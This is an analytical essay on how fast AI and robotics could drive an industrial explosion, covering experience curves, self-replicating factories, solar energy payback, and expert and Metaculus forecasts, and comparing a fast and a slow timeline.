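They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Three doublings is a reasonable middle case, and it roughly matches Todd's projection that costs fall 20% with each doubling.

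If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. The total is

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 3 × 2 = 6 years

| Doublings | Time for each | Years since the start | Size of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 10–12 | 6½ weeks | 5.6 | 4,096 times |
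| All later ones | Ever shorter | 6 | Infinite |

If one doubling were enough to halve the cost, the limit would come after two years. If it took five doublings, the limit would come after ten years. Nothing physical can become infinite, so something has to interrupt the series. Construction time would be an early obstacle. If factories took four months to build, materials would wait about two months on average before producing anything. A doubling that would otherwise take six and a half weeks would then take about eleven, according to Binder's formula for delays.

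### Would a whole economy learn like a single product?

The series assumes that everything in the economy gets cheaper together. Experience curves usually describe one product, such as a solar panel, whose makers can buy better tools and materials from other industries. An economy that has to reproduce all its capital must also keep making the kinds whose costs fall slowly. Suppose half of the cost of its capital falls along the middle curve and the other half never falls. After nine doublings, the first half would cost an eighth as much, but total cost would be 56% of the original, so growth would be 1.8 times as fast instead of eight times. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any kind of capital with a poor experience curve could hold back the rest.

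Mature industries would also learn slowly at first, because learning depends on doubling cumulative production, and theirs is already large. An industry that has long grown at 3% a year has already made about 33 times its current annual output. Even if its output began to double every year, its cumulative production would take more than four and a half years to double. This delay matters a great deal for steel and concrete but hardly at all for humanoid robots, since makers have built so few of them.

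The whole-economy figure of 3 comes from the study by Bloom and colleagues, which is also the basis for the estimate that doubling research eventually raises technology by 25%. It covers every industry, which seems to answer the first problem, but it counts research spending instead of units produced, so it applies to robots only if research spending doubles whenever their number does. It also measures general productivity, which includes savings of labour. American industry has gained enormous experience since 1947, yet the capital it needs per unit of output has risen. Labour was expensive and capital cheap in that period, so the rise doesn't prove that companies couldn't learn to save capital, but it does make past learning weak evidence for the kind an industrial explosion would need.

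Physics also limits how cheap materials can get, because making them takes a minimum amount of energy. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Machines could keep getting cheaper by using less metal, but the energy needed to make each kilogram cannot keep halving.

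### How fast growth could become before energy ran out

Even if learning worked as well as Davidson and Hadshar hope, Earth's energy supply might limit growth first. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 10^14 humanoid robots, each using 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Since companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when they wrote, robot production could grow a billionfold. They start with a one-year doubling time and apply the experience curve to all of that growth.

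This overstates the room for growth. Humanoids could multiply a billionfold only because there are so few of them, and the mines, factories and power stations that would have to multiply with them already exist in large numbers. If energy use rose in step with output, output would grow only 500-fold as energy use went from today's 0.01% of sunlight to 5%. The last column applies the same experience curves to that 500-fold growth.

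| Doublings that halve the cost | Final doubling time, counting from today's humanoids | Final doubling time, counting from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A few days | 3½ months |
| 3 | A few hours | 6½ weeks |
| 1 | Less than a second | 18 hours |

Factories could not double in less than a second, so the calculation that gives this doubling time is unrealistic. With the more realistic starting point, the middle case ends with a doubling time of about six weeks. Learning from production could therefore make growth much faster, but it probably wouldn't bring doubling times down to days.

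### Would superintelligent AI learn more from each robot?

A commenter on Forethought's note thought these curves were too pessimistic because they reflect what human engineers achieved. A superintelligent AI might need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience, so each doubling of production would cut costs further.

One of the note's authors replied that this would give a one-time boost and leave the slope of the curve unchanged. If AI learned ten times as much from each unit, it would learn as much from building 10 billion robots as people would from building 100 billion. In the middle case, a tenfold gain in experience divides the cost of production by 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. That would shorten the first doubling to between five and six months and the six-year total to under three years.

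The commenter asked whether the same reasoning implied that a robot company run by ten-year-olds would match Tesla's prices once it had made ten times as many robots. The author thought the children might stop improving much sooner, and that human engineers might also reach a plateau that AI could pass. The commenter also compared ancient builders, who might have needed a thousand failed rope bridges to get one right, with modern engineers, who can calculate the design and succeed the first time.

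The author agreed that AI's advantage could become extreme if people hit a plateau and AI did not. The one-time boost still seems the safer assumption for the first few doublings, when the factories would use designs that people already understand. Greater intelligence could matter more later, if AI replaced those designs with something people would never have found by trial and error.

### What flies and rats show about factories

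The main evidence that such designs could exist comes from biology. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling roughly every day. Davidson and Hadshar also consider rats, which are stronger and smarter and can double their population in about six weeks.

Days or weeks was originally described as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A commenter objected that evolution may not have found the fastest design, just as the cheetah's top speed is not a limit for vehicles. One author then withdrew the phrase "upper bound" and said the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Engineers might design robots that multiply faster than anything that evolved, but a fly might be too simple to rebuild an economy, and robots that could do so might multiply more slowly.

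Flies show that physics allows fast self-replication, but a factory has a harder job. A fly's food already contains most of the compounds it needs, so measured by closure, other organisms do much of the hardest work. A fly also makes only more flies, while a factory has to produce lathes and transformers on request. Davidson and Hadshar note that nobody can give a fly instructions the way a programmer can program a chip.

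Freitas and Merkle put organisms and machines on the same scale, plotting replication time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed machines. Their trend line is

replication time in days = 206 × M^(1/4)

where M is the mass in kilograms. It gives about a week for a one-milligram fly and ten years for a 100-tonne machine. NASA's proposed Moon factory, at 100 tonnes, was meant to copy itself in one year, so individual designs can miss the line by a factor of ten. A small LEGO robot that assembles copies of itself is unusually fast for its size because it starts with finished parts. Replication time therefore depends on how much a machine has to make for itself, as well as on how big it is.

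### Smaller machines

The engineer Carl Feynman thinks ordinary metalworking could gain from the same effect of size, without molecular machines. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, he proposes the Autofac, a metal shed about a metre across that weighs around 50 kilograms. Inside, a robot 30 centimetres tall runs a lathe, a milling machine and other tools at a fifth of their normal size.

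Feynman starts from the price of machine tools. Subtracting the cost of the steel leaves mostly labour, and he estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build every machine in the shop. A professional machinist gave him a similar figure. At a fifth of the size, a cutting tool moving at normal speed finishes its path in a fifth of the time. The robot works around the clock, which makes it four times faster, but Feynman assumes it is half as quick as a person because it is clumsy:

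1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

The drawback is that small machines make small things. A shop built at one-fifth scale has 1/125 of the mass, so it needs seven doublings, or about eight months, to match the mass of one full-sized shop. But full-sized shops run by the same robots would double only every six months, so the small shops would overtake them in total mass within a year. The small shops could then build larger machines, which would build still larger ones.

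Some parts of a factory don't shrink well. Small machines need proportionally bigger electric motors, and a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly, so Feynman guesses that a steel mill needs at least a cubic metre at a time. Even after Autofacs had built their own steel mill and windmills, each new one would need about a kilogram of supplies from outside, including chips, copper wire and abrasives. That is only 2% of its weight, but a billion Autofacs would need a million tonnes, so their growth would depend on the ordinary economy, as in the earlier example of robots that ran short of bearings.

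A doubling time of five weeks is about one-fifteenth of what Freitas and Merkle's trend line gives for 50 kilograms. It is a plausible target for a machine shop that receives steel castings and electronics, but it does not apply to an economy that also has to make the castings and electronics. Each Autofac draws 3 kilowatts continuously, so the electricity supply would also have to double every five weeks.

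### Energy payback

Another commenter on Forethought's note argued that solar power makes such speeds impossible. The commenter cited a review that found a solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make it, and added that batteries and the factory itself would lengthen this time. By this argument, a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself.

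The limit is real but slightly looser than that. If all the energy from panels goes into making more panels, their number can grow at a continuous rate of 1 divided by the payback time. A payback time of one year allows a growth rate of 1 per year, which means doubling in 0.69 years, or about eight months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* finds that solar electricity has a payback time of about 1.6 years with present technology, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. When Binder assumes the whole economy runs on solar power, the maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48, even without offices or construction delays. An economy that relies on today's solar panels therefore cannot reach the range of 1 to 2 that he gives for better use of known methods.

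Replies to the commenter pointed out that duckweed, which also lives on sunlight, can double within days, so the payback time comes from current panels, not from solar energy itself. The original commenter mostly agreed, but expected fragility to set a limit, because a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless.

Part 4 estimates how far engineers could improve solar panels. Most of the material in a modern panel is there to make it last for decades outdoors. Binder's alternative is a thin plastic film with a light-absorbing layer, designed to last one year and stapled to the ground so it doesn't blow away. Making the film takes about 0.1 megajoules per watt of average output, which it generates in a little over a day. Most of the remaining energy required is for moving and storing the power.

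| Solar system | Energy payback | Shortest doubling time, counting factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Even with twelve days of transport delay at every step, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. This is a good answer to the claim that solar power must take a year to double, but the design needs technology that nobody has proved at scale. Its solar cells are not yet in mass production, and one catalyst in its batteries has run for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, two to three doublings above current world energy use. Builders could extract iodine from seawater, but would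 probably need a design without caesium.

Even if energy were completely free, the growth rate in Binder's model would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. For the economy to double in weeks, engineers would have to redesign those industries as radically as the solar panel. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably grow that fast. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are much harder to estimate from basic physics.

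## Forecasts of when it could start and how fast it would run

Binder's doubling times start from the day machines can do all physical work, but Binder does not predict when that will be. Other forecasters give dates for different milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gives a median estimate of another 50 years before AI no longer needs people to sustain it. Both forecasts could be right, because AI could do research in a data centre long before robots could mine copper or repair a power line.

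The forecasts concern five different events, which would probably happen in this order:

1. AI can do people's cognitive work.
2. Robots can do most manual work.
3. Factories make these robots by the tens of millions.
4. Supply chains run without people.
5. Physical output doubles for the first time.

Output could double while supply chains still need people, because the first doubling may require machines to do only about half of all tasks.

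### The forecasts compared

Most of the dates for robot skills come from Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions. Epoch AI launched a series of robotics questions there alongside Denain and Rivière's report. The table uses the Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* and the Metaculus list *Questions by exmateriae*, which includes a question about building houses. It also includes Bank of America's projection of humanoid shipments, from Fortune (2026), and a guess about what superintelligent AI could do for robot production, made by a commenter on Todd's essay.

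Economists have mostly forecast GDP instead. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and other groups what would happen if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. They also cite a 2024 estimate by the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu.

| Event | Author | Date of forecast | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
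| AI can replace the best AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI can do all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Robots can build a personal computer on their own | Metaculus | June 2026 | August 2030 | – |
| Robots can build a small house on their own | Metaculus | December 2026 | August 2032 | – |
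| Makers ship 1.2 million humanoids a year | Bank of America | March 2026 | 2030 | – |
| 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots exist | Lee | Undated | 10–20 years | Counting from a prototype that matches a person |
| Makers produce a billion humanoids a year | Commenter on Todd's essay | Undated | About a year | Counting from superintelligence, with governments waiving rules |
| AI can sustain and expand itself without people | Cotra | Undated | More likely than not within 10 years | – |
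| AI can sustain and expand itself without people | Lee | Undated | Median of 50 years, under 10% within 20 | – |
| First doubling of physical output | Binder | August 2026 | Several years, about four for electricity | Counting from AGI |
| Later doublings | Binder | August 2026 | About a year each | Full automation, nearly everything reinvested |
| Doublings once robots replace workers | Davidson and Hadshar | 2025 | About a year at first, then faster | AGI and robots that can do any physical task |
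| Doublings once robots replace workers | Shulman | 2023–2024 | Some months each | AGI and capable robots |
| US GDP growth by 2050 | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | 3.5% a year | AI and robots surpass people at most tasks by 2030 |
| AI's contribution to US GDP over a decade | Acemoglu | 2024 | About 1% in total | AI stays much as it was in 2023 |

Binder's "several years" is compatible with Davidson and Hadshar's "about a year" because his figure includes the transition from today's economy, after which he also expects yearly doublings. Shulman expects a faster pace, but none of the four gives a year for the doublings to start.

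### How much the AI dates tell us

The 2027 date concerns AI researchers, not robots. Lifland and colleagues define the event as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and rely on the best people in the world. Their second event covers all white-collar work but no manual work, and they think it has a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier because of new evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, there was less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 under even the most aggressive version of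 their model.

That surprise is evidence for faster progress, but it also shows how unreliable such models are. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. After the METR estimate, the group's simple extrapolations put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations use data from a single company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

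Larger panels have been more cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), nearly all the experts' forecasts are far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half the variation in those forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel made these forecasts a year before METR's estimate, so they are weak evidence against the 2027 date.

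Some forecasts of "general AI" include robots. Longterm Wiki reproduces a Metaculus question that requires an AI to pass a two-hour conversation test and have general robotic capabilities. In March 2026 the estimate was September 2032. Part of the five-year gap between that date and Lifland and colleagues' 2027 could be the time needed to develop robot skills, rather than disagreement about AI.

### From capable AI to capable robots

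If the Metaculus estimates are right, robots will be able to assemble a computer about three years after AI can replace AI researchers, and build a small house about five years after. Computer parts are standardised, which makes assembly easier to learn, but fitting them takes millimetre precision. Building a house involves more kinds of work in a less predictable setting. Only 19 people had answered the computer question and 16 the house question, so neither estimate deserves much weight.

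In an October 2025 copy of Metaculus (2024), a somewhat larger group of 53 forecasters estimated that someone would develop a reliable general household robot in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. If AI that can do office work arrived in 2027, the late end of that range would put robots that can do housework more than a decade behind it.

In July 2026, Metaculus estimated a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in October 2025. Unitree's G1 already costs less than $20,000, so most of the remaining doubt is presumably about whether a cheap robot can learn new tasks this way.

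The length of this gap depends largely on whether robots mainly lack good control, as Cotra argues, or also need better bodies, as Lee argues.

### From a capable robot to millions of them

Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. That means doubling about every 13 months, much slower than the recent pace of every five or six months. The 2030 figure is a little below the 1.5–3 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge in demand. The projection is therefore consistent with robots improving gradually, but probably not with robots suddenly becoming able to do most manual work.

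The commenter on Todd's essay imagines a much faster expansion. With only human engineers, the commenter guesses that production could grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion in five years. With superintelligent AI overseeing every step, it might take about one year. The human-only guess already looks too fast, since none of Denain and Rivière's main wartime cases grew even fivefold a year. The one-year guess is harder to believe because, starting from 200,000 humanoids a year, output would have to double about once a month, much faster than anyone can build factories today. Superintelligent AI might find a way to do this, but the commenter doesn't describe one.

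Lee's estimate of 10–20 years starts from a much better robot, a prototype with everything a person's body offers, and covers the time needed to make it cheap, durable and easy to repair. Part of the dispute is whether robots need all that. Another comment in the discussion of Todd's essay suggests that a factory robot could be useful even if it wore out within a year, had to stay plugged in and did some tasks at half a person's speed. If so, mass production could begin years before anyone built Lee's prototype.

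### From millions of robots to supply chains without people

Cotra and Lee debate what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to maintain and expand itself even if every human died. An industrial explosion could start before AI reached this point, because people could still do the last few unautomated tasks during the early doublings. Self-sufficient AI could also grow too slowly to cause an explosion, for example by 3% a year.

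Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years because companies are trying to automate physical and cognitive work at the same time, and she expects AI to become much more intelligent. Lee gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He expects machines to do 95–99% of many jobs while people carry parts, unload trucks and make repairs. These tasks are spread around the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site. Lee thinks AI could run a society, with people following its instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people.

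Reliance on unwritten knowledge could also delay an industrial explosion. Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Her reply is stronger for chipmakers than for the many small suppliers whose work would be less profitable to automate. She expects general-purpose robots to do that work.

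### Why economists forecast so little growth

Acemoglu and Binder mostly address different questions. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over a decade. He reasons that most of the tasks AI can affect either have low value or are ones it can't yet do reliably. Binder, who appears to have this analysis in mind, puts the gain at about 1% of GDP and objects that the analysis essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. Because the estimate covers what that AI would do for office work, it isn't evidence about robots that can build factories.

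The survey is a better test because its questions concern much more capable machines. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 ordinary people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In the rapid scenario, robots can help in any home or factory by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people. The economists expect GDP to grow by only 3.5% a year by 2050 in that scenario, compared with a median forecast of 2.5% when no scenario is specified. At 3.5%, GDP would take 20 years to double.

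The economists' forecasts differ from Binder's partly because of definitions. The economists forecast GDP rather than tonnes of steel, and the researchers told them that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Robots that can "assist" in a factory may also be unable to run its whole supply chain. But these differences don't seem large enough to explain the gap. In Binder's model, energy output doubles in under seven years even when the economy invests only 30% of its output and construction is slow. The economists must expect companies to build far less or start far later than they do in the model.

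Karger and colleagues find that forecasts of the long-run economy differ mostly because people disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. Economists also disagree with one another. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year after AGI, fast enough to double in about four years.

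### A fast and a slow scenario

Two examples show how the gaps add up. The fast one assumes that AI can do all office work by the end of 2027, which Lifland and colleagues give about even odds. It also assumes that robots need only one more year, because control was the main thing they lacked. Owners then invest half of output, and materials are tied up for half a year on average before new plants start operating. With Binder's figures, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. Companies build the robots during those years, so this adds no separate delay.

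The slow scenario assumes that AI reaches the same level at the end of 2040, midway between the dates Binder mentions, 2030 and 2050. Robots take another ten years to become dexterous and reliable, the minimum Brooks expects between a laboratory demonstration and 99.9% success. Making them cheap and durable takes 15 more years, the middle of Lee's range, and owners expand heavy industry only after that. They invest 30% of output and materials are delayed by a year, so the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

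| Event | Fast scenario | Slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all office work | End of 2027 | End of 2040 |
| Robots can do most manual work | End of 2028 | End of 2050 |
| Robots are cheap, durable and plentiful | During the build-out | End of 2065 |
| Physical output has doubled | Spring 2033 | Autumn 2072 |

In the fast scenario, a second doubling would follow in 2035. In the slow one, ordinary growth of 3% a year would have tripled output before the build-out began.

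The fast dates apply only to the United States, the one country Binder's model covers. The world as a whole would take longer, unless robot makers expanded faster than Denain and Rivière expect.

The scenarios end 39 years apart. The date of capable AI accounts for only 13 of those years, robot dexterity for nine, the wait for cheap and durable robots for 15, and the build-out for a little over two. If AI arrived at the end of 2027 but everything else took as long as in the slow scenario, output would not double until 2059. Someone could therefore accept Lifland and colleagues' forecast and still expect no industrial explosion for decades.

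Superintelligence could change this by shortening all the later steps. Todd guesses that it could make robot production expand two to ten times faster. Suppose it cut the slow scenario's 25 years of robot development to five, and the build-out to 2.4 years, the minimum in Binder's model with 2017 methods. The first doubling would then come in 2048 instead of 2072, or in 2035 if AI arrived at the end of 2027. So the date of capable AI matters most if superintelligence follows soon afterwards and can greatly speed up engineering. Otherwise, progress in robotics matters at least as much.

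Someone who is unsure about every step should probably expect a date between the two scenarios, because it would be a coincidence if all the steps were fast or all were slow. The extremes are more likely if one cause, such as superintelligence, affects every step.

### Early signs at each step

One measure of progress in automating cognitive work is the share of AI research that AI does without people. Anthropic has published such figures, and Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from them to predict superhuman AI researchers in late 2027. A broader sign would be companies giving AI entire remote jobs, including jobs it wasn't specially trained for. If AI kept taking over research but still failed at ordinary office jobs, the 2027 date would matter less for industry.

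Cotra would plot how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots companies make. She would move her forecast dates later if general-purpose robot control stagnated over the next couple of years. If a robot passed the car-wiring test described earlier, that would be a stronger sign of progress than more videos of robots folding laundry.

The first sign of mass deployment would probably be repeat orders from factories, since most humanoids now go to laboratories and reception desks. Orders for gear-cutting machines should also rise before robot production does. Lee regards humanoids as the main warning sign, and would conclude that he had been too pessimistic if their numbers rose quickly even though they were unimpressive. Large investments would be visible too. In December 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that a company or state would launch a $500 billion project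 to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. At $30,000 each, $500 billion would buy nearly 17 million robots if none of it went on factories.

Cotra proposes tracking supply chains by counting the people needed to keep today's AI systems running, from miners to chip technicians, which she guesses is tens of millions. If that number fell while chip and power production grew, machines would be taking over the work of sustaining and building themselves. If it levelled off in the millions, Lee's last few per cent would be proving hard to automate.

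Output of machinery and metals should first double well before electricity output does, and construction should take a growing share of total output. An ordinary investment boom could look much the same for a year or two, but unlike an industrial explosion, it would slow down once factories had no one left to hire.
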